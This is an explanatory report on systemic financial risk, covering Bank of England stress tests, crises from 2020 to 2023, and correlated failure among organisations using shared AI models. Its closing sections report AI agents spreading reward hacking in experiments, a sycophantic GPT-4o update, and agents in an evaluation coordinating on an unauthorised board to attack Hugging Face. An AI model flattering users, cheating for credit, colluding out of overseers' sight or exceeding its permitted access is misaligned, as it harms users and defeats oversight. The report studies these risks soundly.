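That finding, the Bank's most reassuring, depended on firms' positions on 31 October 2023 and was out of date by the time the Bank published its final report 13 months later. Hedge funds had gone from lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed to being net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if lenders cut this borrowing by 10%, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of extra gilts, more than doubling the sales in the exercise.

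The Bank has since developed simulations that its staff can run when needed, which should make such findings easier to update. The simulations still depend on assumptions about how firms behave. Even in the original exercise, firms were predicting their own behaviour, and managers might be more cautious in a real panic than they predicted.

### The private markets exercise

In December 2025 the Bank began a second exercise, on private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, while private credit funds lend to companies directly. Most of these investments have no regular market price, so measures such as SRISK are of little use here.

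The Bank does not regulate private equity firms and cannot force them to take part in its stress test, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*. But 17 managers of private investments agreed to join, including Apollo, Blackstone and Carlyle, as did 29 banks, institutional investors and other firms. The 17 managers account for about a third of recent British private equity buyouts and half of British private credit activity. This is good coverage for a voluntary exercise, but supervisors know less about the managers who stayed out.

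In June 2026 the Bank sent them a scenario in which a severe global recession unfolds over five years. Share prices fall by 35%, inflation rises to 7% and the British economy shrinks by 4%, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). In the scenario, the Bank also raises interest rates to 7%, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Bank of England reveals stress test for private markets* (2026).

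The longer period suits these markets, where investors usually cannot demand their money back overnight. The Bank of England found that 96% of the private equity investment in British companies was in funds that do not let investors withdraw during the fund's life. Just under a quarter of the private credit was in funds that allow withdrawals at set times, typically every three months.

In the first stage of the exercise, the Bank collected information on more than 520 British companies. About 130 had private equity investment, about 440 had private credit, and some had both. The median company had debts of about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and certain accounting charges. For a company with that much debt at a variable interest rate, each percentage point rise in the rate would take about 6% of those earnings.

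Only about 5% of the private credit was due for repayment by the end of 2027, but half was due by 2030, when the scenario ends. Many companies would therefore have to replace their loans during the imagined recession. The next stage is meant to show whether they could.

An industry source quoted in Alternative Credit Investor's *BoE faces balancing act over “severe” private credit stress test* (2026) warned that the Bank of England's stress test results could mislead if the Bank presented them on their own, because private credit funds typically have less leverage than banks. The Bank's early findings partly support this, since about half of the funds seemed to have little or no borrowing secured on their assets. But the companies they own or lend to are heavily in debt, so a supervisor who looked only at the funds would miss much of the leverage.

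The Bank expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027. It is also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

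## What has system-wide supervision failed to see since 2008?

Since 2008 the authorities have usually known where the financial system was weak. Their mistakes have more often been about how much firms would sell, how quickly, and who else would be selling at the same time. Four episodes between 2020 and 2023 exposed such mistakes, and in three, governments or central banks had to step in to stop the trouble from spreading.

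### The dash for cash, March 2020

When Covid-19 spread beyond China in late February 2020, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in a crisis. They bought so many American government bonds, known as Treasuries, that the yield on the 10-year bond fell from about 1.5% at the start of February to 0.57% on 9 March. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises.) Within days they were selling Treasuries too, because they wanted cash more than anything else. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) dates this "dash for cash" from about 11 to 23 March.

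Several groups needed cash at once. Companies that expected to lose revenue wanted money in the bank. Investors pulled out of prime money market funds, which make short-term loans to companies and banks and which many investors treat as cash. They withdrew $125 billion from the American funds, or 11% of the total. Institutions took out about 30% of the money in the prime funds open to them. A safeguard may have increased the withdrawals, because a fund could charge for withdrawals or block them if its most easily sold assets dropped below 30% of the total, which gave investors a reason to leave before that happened.

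Hedge funds added to the selling. Many had borrowed heavily for the "basis trade", in which a fund buys Treasuries, sells contracts to deliver them later, and profits from a small gap between the two prices. In mid-March the gap widened, the trades lost money and lenders demanded more margin. Hedge funds unwound almost $90 billion of these trades during the month. Foreign holders, including some central banks, sold about $300 billion of Treasuries, a record.

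Banks that trade bonds normally buy what others are selling, but they could not or would not take this much. Market depth for 10-year Treasuries, a measure of how much people can trade without moving the price, fell to 93% below its February average. Falling prices led to more margin calls and more sales.

Central banks ended the panic by buying bonds and lending freely. The assets of the G7 countries' central banks grew by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Promises to buy bonds also helped. The extra interest that companies paid on their bonds began to fall on 23 March, when the Federal Reserve said it would buy such bonds, although it did not start buying them in the market until 12 May.

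The authorities had already written about most of these weaknesses. In 2017 the FSB made recommendations on funds that let investors withdraw money faster than the funds can sell their assets. The Bank of England discussed the risks of leveraged funds in several reports. American regulators could see from Form PF that the 25 largest hedge funds accounted for half of the industry's borrowing. Nobody seems to have expected so many kinds of investor to need cash in the same fortnight, and to raise it by selling the world's safest asset. The FSB considered each firm's defensive behaviour individually rational, which makes this another case of the fallacy of composition.

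The FSB warned in November 2020 that the structures behind the turmoil were still in place, and in 2021 it published proposals for safer money market funds. In 2022 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that governments had made less progress on leverage outside the banks. In November 2026 the Bank of England was still describing highly leveraged hedge funds following similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets.

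### Archegos, March 2021

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's wealth. It belonged to Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and made large bets on a few companies' shares through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays the client if a share price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to cover what it may owe. The client puts down only a deposit, so $100 million is enough to bet on $500 million of shares with a 20% deposit, or about $1.3 billion with a 7.5% deposit.

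According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which its board commissioned, the bank cut Archegos's standard deposit from an average of about 20% to 7.5% in 2019, after Archegos said a competitor offered better terms. Archegos had similar arrangements with other banks, and none of them knew the full size of its bets.

Regulators did not have full information about Archegos either. American rules exempted family offices such as Archegos from filing Form PF, and investors did not have to disclose large stakes in companies if they held them through swaps. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, cites an American finding that Archegos held more than half the shares of five companies by late March 2021, counting its swaps. Archegos's own bets had probably pushed up the share prices that made it look so successful. One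 company's shares rose by 80% in about six weeks while Archegos quadrupled its position in them.

On 22 March the shares of ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall, and two days later another large holding lost 20%. Archegos used up its cash on margin calls. On the evening of 25 March it told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9–10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to wait while it sold its positions gradually. They refused, declared it in default and sold the shares. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS about $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

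ESMA later searched the EU's derivatives records and found that Archegos's positions with EU banks had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. A supervisor looking for this growth could have seen it. But according to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), risk officers doubted that such data would prevent a repeat, and the banks had no access to it.

Credit Suisse had enough information of its own to act. By August 2020 it estimated that it could lose about $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. Archegos was also far over its limit in the bank's stress test, so the bank switched to a milder scenario, which Archegos also failed. One analyst worried that other banks held the same positions and that Archegos could be forced to sell if banks demanded more margin. Credit Suisse still paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin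 between 11 and 19 March 2021.

ESMA concluded that the collapse had not harmed financial stability, because markets were calm and the banks had enough capital. American rules on reporting such swaps took effect that November. British regulators told banks to review how they lend to clients of this kind. Breeden (2022) argued in *Risks from leverage* that lenders should insist on seeing a fund's total leverage, much as a mortgage lender asks about credit card debt.

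### British pension funds, September 2022

A pension scheme that has promised to pay fixed pensions for decades needs more money today if long-term interest rates fall. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds protect schemes against this by buying gilts partly with borrowed money, which leaves the schemes more to invest in shares. This is risky because the gilts lose value when interest rates rise, which increases the funds' leverage.

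Baroness Penn told the House of Lords that in 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had examined whether pension schemes could withstand an immediate rise of one percentage point in gilt yields (Parallel Parliament, 2022). A speaker in another debate complained that the Bank had based the figure on past market moves and had not thought widely enough (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Markets*, 2022).

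On 23 September 2022 the British government announced a "growth plan" with large tax cuts, and 30-year gilt yields rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that most pension schemes had tested for a rise of one point but were facing 1.6, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

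Suppose a fund has £25 of capital and has borrowed £75 to buy £100 of 30-year gilts that yield 3.7%.

| Rise in yield | Value of gilts | Capital left | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £25 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 point | £84 | £9 | 9 to 1 |
| 1.3 points | £80 | £5 | 16 to 1 |
| 1.6 points | £76 | £1 | 62 to 1 |

The fund survives the rise that the committee had examined, although its leverage more than doubles. After a rise of 1.6 points, its capital is almost gone, and it has to sell gilts or ask its investors for cash.

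The most vulnerable funds were pooled ones, which manage money for many small pension schemes together and made up only 10–15% of the LDI market. Schemes typically had a week or two to send more money, but the gilt market was moving much faster than that. According to *Letter from Jon Cunliffe* (2022), fund managers' reports to the Bank implied at least £50 billion of extra gilt sales in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On 27 September the 30-year gilt yield rose by 0.67 percentage points between morning and evening. The Bank stepped in the next day and bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days.

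The pension schemes were becoming healthier. Between the end of 2021 and September 2022, rising interest rates cut the value of the pensions they owed by 36%, while their assets fell by only 20%. A supervisor checking whether each scheme could pay its pensions would have found the sector in better shape shortly before it caused a crisis in the gilt market. Many schemes had the money their LDI funds needed but could not get it to them in time. The 2018 scenario was too mild, but a harsher one would also have needed to include these delays and the effect of the funds all selling at once.

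While the Bank was buying, LDI funds raised over £40 billion and sold more than £30 billion of gilts to reduce their leverage. Regulators then made the funds keep larger reserves. ESMA later found that limits on interest-rate risk had made sterling LDI funds more resilient, according to RegTech Analyst's *ESMA flags systemic risks from leveraged AIFs and VaR UCITS funds*.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, March 2023

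Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology companies, had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The bonds lost value as the Federal Reserve raised rates. By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital. It could avoid taking those losses only as long as its depositors kept their money in the bank.

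On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed it on 10 March. In 2008, depositors took about ten days to withdraw $17 billion from Washington Mutual, a larger bank.

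Supervisors had known about many of SVB's problems. In the review it published in April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did find. KQED reported that rule changes in 2019 had exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Federal Reserve accepted that tougher requirements might not have saved SVB but thought they would probably have made it more resilient.

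American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the Federal Reserve should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate rises instead of the looser rules. The rate rises do explain why the bonds lost value, but most other banks survived the same rises.

American banks had suffered similar losses on their bonds. These unrealised losses totalled about $620 billion at the end of 2022, and the head of the government's deposit insurer quoted that figure in a speech four days before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) closed. The common exposure was therefore public knowledge, but supervisors had not foreseen that the failure of one mid-sized bank would make depositors look for others like it. The government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend to banks against the full face value of their bonds.

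Credit Suisse had gone through years of scandals and losses, including Archegos, and customers moved more than 100 billion Swiss francs out of the bank in the last quarter of 2022. Its core capital was then about 14% of its risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the minimum. The run resumed after SVB failed, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take the bank over. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of globally important banks, so it had to hold extra capital and was supervised more closely, but this was not enough once customers had lost confidence.

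### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

Private credit has an estimated $2 trillion under management, according to City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability*. Supervisors became more worried after two American companies, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, collapsed in September 2025. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, has compared some of the riskier lending to the subprime mortgages that preceded the 2008 crisis.

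These warnings are more specific than most of those before 2008, but the authorities still struggle to measure the risk. In January 2026 a House of Lords committee warned that there was too little data on private markets. It also wanted the Bank to speed up its stress test of these markets, but Bailey refused, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*. Private credit could change a lot before the test's final report in 2027, as hedge funds' borrowing did during the Bank's previous system-wide exercise.

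Banks are part of this market too. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* puts British banks' lending linked to private markets at 8% of everything they have committed to lend to businesses and financial firms. Even a bank's own records may not show for certain how much risk it is taking. Central Banking's *BoE probes Barclays’ handling of private credit loans* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Bank of England supervisors were investigating how Barclays had accounted for derivatives linked to private credit loans, following an internal complaint.

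The Bank said in July 2026 that weaknesses in credit markets and elsewhere had persisted and in some cases grown, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). In November it also raised the concern that the borrowing used to fund AI data centres and similar investments was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". It thought this made several weaknesses more likely to cause trouble at the same time. An exercise that studies one market at a time could miss that combined risk.

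### Why did supervisors not prevent these episodes?

Gaps in the regulatory perimeter explain only some of these failures. The trouble started outside the perimeter with Archegos and, to some extent, with the hedge funds of March 2020. But the firms that lost money on Archegos were large, closely supervised banks, and SVB was well inside the perimeter. The British pension schemes and the managers of their LDI funds had different regulators. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the Financial Conduct Authority oversaw the managers, and the Bank of England was concerned with the gilt market. That looks more like the "underlap" Tucker described in Britain before 2008 than a lack of regulation.

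Another explanation is that the authorities had tested for the wrong crisis. The LDI scenario relied on past moves in yields. The Federal Reserve's main stress tests for 2022 and 2023 assumed deep recessions in which interest rates fell, which would have helped a bank like SVB, though SVB was not yet due to take the test. Credit Suisse's standard scenarios applied the same shock to the whole market, so they did not capture the risk from a client with enormous bets on a few shares. Supervisors can avoid this problem by starting with a failure and asking what could cause it, as the Bank of England has done in testing clearing houses.

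The best overall explanation is that people often saw a risk and did not act, so better tests would not have been enough. Credit Suisse did not want to lose a client, and the Federal Reserve's supervisors did not make SVB fix the problems they had found. The FSB had no power to impose its recommendations on funds.

The fund industry's response to the FSB's review was closer to a fourth explanation, that nobody could have predicted the event. The ICI (2020), which represents American investment funds, called March 2020 "first and foremost a health crisis" in a statement by its president. A supervisor can notice that hedge funds have borrowed too much to survive a rush for cash without knowing what will start one, even though no financial supervisor could have been expected to forecast a pandemic or a British budget that investors would hate. The speed of the run on SVB is a better example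 of something new, although supervisors could have given more attention to the over 90% of its deposits that were too large to be fully insured.

### What the failures leave out

A list of crises makes supervision look worse than it is, because nobody can list the crises it prevented. In 2020 the FSB found that large banks had more capital, more liquid assets and less leverage than before 2008, and that this helped them absorb that year's shock. The biggest British banks had more than three times as much capital, relative to their risk-weighted assets, as before the financial crisis. Companies drew heavily on their credit lines in March 2020, and the banks provided the money. If the banks had been as weak as in 2007, there would probably have been a banking crisis that month as well as a bond market crisis.

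But the pandemic only partly tested the banks, because governments supported households and companies on a huge scale, which kept many loans from going bad. Some banks were also reluctant to use their capital buffers. The FSB's *Lessons learnt from the COVID-19 pandemic from a financial stability perspective* (2021) concluded that the way these buffers work might need more attention.

There are also signs that the repairs to the gilt market have worked. When French government bond yields jumped in 2026, the Bank of England found that the effect on gilts was limited and the market was working well. The reforms to LDI funds may have helped, but the shock may just have been too small to cause a crisis.

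### Is resilience worth more than foresight?

If supervisors are bad at predicting what will go wrong, they could focus less on prediction and more on making firms able to survive almost anything. Capital absorbs a loss whether it comes from mortgages, a pandemic or a family office. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee similarly describes its aim as a system prepared for a wide range of risks. The record since 2020 supports this approach. Archegos cost banks more than $10 billion without causing a wider crisis, and the banks did not need to have foreseen the loss to have enough capital to absorb it.

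But firms need the right kind of resilience. Capital did little for Credit Suisse when its customers left. The LDI funds needed cash within days, and the improving finances of their pension schemes did not provide it. Judging which firms need capital, which need cash and how much is enough requires some idea of what might go wrong. In 2018, the reserves that looked sufficient for a one-point rise in yields relied on an implicit forecast of how far yields would rise, which proved wrong.

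Making individual firms safer can also move the danger elsewhere. After 2008, regulators required more derivatives users to post margin, so that one firm's default would not bring down others. Breeden considers this an essential reform, but points out that it increases firms' need for cash when markets become volatile. In March 2020, some firms were unprepared for the margin calls, and their efforts to raise cash may have added to the selling.

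Central banks can stop almost any panic by creating money. They have done so repeatedly, but each rescue gives investors a reason to expect another and take more risk. The FSB warned about this after March 2020 and wanted firms to be strong enough that central banks would rarely need to step in.

That strength is hard to maintain when nothing seems to be going wrong. In December 2025 the Bank of England reduced its estimate of how much capital British banks need, the first such cut since the financial crisis, while warning that risks to the financial system had risen that year, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The two positions can be consistent if the banks had more capital than they needed and the new risks lay mostly elsewhere, but the Bank could only conclude this by judging where the risks were.

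General resilience is therefore the better protection against surprises such as a pandemic or an unusually fast run. Supervisors still need to look for weaknesses across the system to decide where to build resilience. They can do this without predicting the date of the next crisis, but they need to know which firms would have to sell assets or withdraw money at the same time, and have the power to make those firms prepare.

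## Do organisations that use the same AI model fail together?

Organisations that use the same AI model can expect to share many of its mistakes. Tests show that even models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Far less is known about how often, in practice, a shared model has caused organisations to harm the same people or fail at the same time.

A shared model can cause common exposure in three ways. It can make the same error for every organisation that uses it, its provider can change it for all of them at once, or it can become unavailable. Contagion is also possible because AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, can pick up bad behaviour from one another.

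In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish the risk posed by one widely used model from the risk that several models fail in the same way. A biased language model used in hiring, lending and content moderation is an example of single-model risk. Multi-model risk arises when institutions use different models trained on similar data. A deployer can escape a fault in one model by changing provider, unless the new provider's model has the same fault.

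### The early theory

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed that employers can end up with worse staff overall if they all adopt the same hiring algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate than any alternative they have.

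Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, one of whom is excellent. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has its own recruiter, who ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time. Both firms could instead use the same algorithm, which ranks this candidate first 80% of the time and last 20% of the time.

| | Chance that firm A hires the excellent candidate | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
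|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes, and both do worse than if they had both kept their recruiters. Neither firm gains by going back to its recruiter alone, because its own chance would drop from 40% to 36%.

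In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether AI systems that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect in their tests. The results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted the model to each task. The tests did not cover today's chatbots or agents.

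### How much agreement is too much?

Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right on 90% of questions and make independent errors. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance.

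One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the possible extra agreement occurred:

excess agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results matched on 91% of questions, the excess would be 9 points out of a possible 18, or 0.5. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave to each answer.

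A simpler method is to look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for two large collections of test results. The first, Helm, is published by Stanford and covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing among them would match a third of the time. The Helm models matched about 60% of the time. The second collection, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

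Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more alike in their errors. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A deployer that used one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against the other's errors.

More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. Organisations that each sensibly choose one of the best models can therefore end up with similar mistakes. Both papers are from 2025 and the models they tested are now old, but the trend gives little reason to think newer models make less similar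 mistakes.

### Nine models, two votes

Organisations sometimes ask several models the same question and take a majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well this protects against errors, using nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models decided how two sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

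In the main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time.

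When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. An organisation that treated a unanimous vote as proof would have been overconfident.

The test is harsh in some ways, because people often disagreed about these sentences and the majority was not always clearly right. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, they were worth about two votes.

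### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and two models get all of them right. On the hard half, each gets 60% right, independently of the other. Each model is then right on 80% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall in the hard half.

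Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this could undermine the 2025 results. They reanalysed Helm and a larger set of Hugging Face results with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the Kim study.

However, the statistical model estimates how hard each question is from the AI models' own mistakes. If every AI model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it will simply look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost disappeared, and it came back as they added models from other companies. They concluded that the Helm results could reflect either real independence or a monoculture so complete that the method can't detect it. The Hugging Face models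 came from a wider range of developers and clustered by developer, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some monoculture.

Kohli's experiment partly avoids this problem because it estimates each question's difficulty from how much people disagreed, not from the models' errors. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Some questions may still be easy for people and hard for any language model, but that would be a shared weakness.

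The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for assessing the harm. If three lenders wrongly refuse someone with an unusual application, the harm to the applicant is the same whether the lenders' models are alike or the application is hard for any model to judge. But choosing more varied models could fix the problem only if the lenders' models are alike. If the application is hard for every model, a person needs to review it.

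### Rejected everywhere

Researchers have studied the effects of monoculture most closely in hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated markets in which each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of the applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used a varied mix of models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job description, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

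Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so agreeing to reject them was no mistake. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared bias. They gave ten openly available models a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call back. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and ran each version 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more often than not. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded.

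Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified, which employers would want. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older candidates. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction, and the exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

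An employer that checked only its own model might find a modest preference for younger people, but it could not tell that applicants it rejected would face the same preference at other firms. Bone and colleagues therefore concluded that auditing models one at a time is not enough. They used invented profiles and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the percentages do not measure how many people real employers exclude.

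Raghavan, who helped to start this field, now thinks that critics have exaggerated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs and each firm hires one person, ten will be left without a job however the firms rank them. Even with a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so monoculture can change who misses out on a job but not how many people do.

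This argument is strong for jobs, but it depends on there being a fixed number of them. Insurers have no quota of claims to pay, and banks can close any number of accounts that a model flags as suspicious. If a shared model wrongly rejects a certain kind of claim, no other claimant gets the money instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms would lead to more people being hired if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but they reply that this assumes extra jobs. That is a good answer for hiring but not for insurance claims.

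Kim and colleagues' own simulations support part of the argument. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs were happier with them if all firms used one model, because applicants the model favoured could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could send only a few applications. But firms with a shared model hired fewer of the best applicants, as Kleinberg and Raghavan had predicted. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on such losses in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

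### One change for every user

A provider can introduce a fault into products that worked well the day before. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The new version flattered people excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

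OpenAI said that in tests before the release, the standard measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery that could have stopped the release. Users soon noticed the change because it was conspicuous, but they would probably have taken much longer to notice a small shift in how the model judged loan applications.

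The case is better evidence of a risk to individuals than to deployers. Companies that build products on a model can often choose a fixed, dated version, which an update to ChatGPT does not change, and test a new version before adopting it. Two organisations that say they use the same model may therefore be using different versions, so a change can reach them months apart. But providers eventually retire old versions, and every deployer still using one then has to switch.

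### Losing the model altogether

Keeping to a fixed version of a model doesn't help if the model becomes unavailable. In the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026, a deployer that used one Anthropic model as the backup for another might have gained little. A deployer that had arranged to switch from Claude to ChatGPT would have avoided disruption for about 80 minutes, until ChatGPT slowed down too.

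A backup can also fail because too many organisations have chosen it. Suppose three providers each handle a third of all requests and can take on 20% more than usual. If one fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each will receive 50% more requests than usual. Both may then slow down for everyone, including customers who never used the provider that failed. A deployer that tests its backup on an ordinary day would not discover this problem. Nobody has shown that this happened in September.

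Governments can cause longer interruptions. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The models were unavailable for 19 days, whereas the September failures lasted about three hours. Organisations could reasonably wait out the September failures, but they needed another plan for the June withdrawal.

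In other respects the June withdrawal was easier to cope with, because it applied to two models and deployers could in principle fall back on an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. An organisation that used the models to draft emails could switch in minutes, but one that had spent months testing them for medical or legal work might have had to repeat the tests. How well deployers managed is unclear, as there seems to be no public count of the products that stopped working, the deployers that switched or the errors they made with models they had not tested properly.

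### When agents copy one another

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating. Vaid preregistered the experiments, committing to their design before running them, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

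Of the agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is contagion, because the agents changed their behaviour after seeing what another agent had done. With common exposure, they would have cheated even without seeing each other's work. Separating the agents, or hiding their work from one another, should slow contagion, but it would not reduce a tendency to cheat that every copy of a model already had.

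The two risks can also combine. If all the agents in a network run on the same model, a bad example that sways one is likely to sway the others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) note that few of the agents refused to take part, and argue from this case that nearly identical agents can fail together.

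The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for one company, and those in Vaid's experiments worked in teams or networks that Vaid had set up. Agents belonging to different organisations may have fewer chances to watch one another, though those chances will increase as more of them negotiate, trade and share code. We can't tell from either case how readily cheating would spread between organisations.

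### Why users of one model may not fail together

Deployers usually adapt a foundation model to particular uses, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. An insurer might give the model its claims rules and past decisions, while a law firm might connect it to a library of contracts. If the model is bad at reading handwritten forms, the insurer has a problem, but the law firm may never notice.

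Varying the instructions alone seems to make less difference than one might hope. Kohli reworded the instructions to all nine models and changed the order of the possible answers, and the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9, because it made their errors more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI models to check online product descriptions, combined models and instructions into 21 judges. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than new instructions did.

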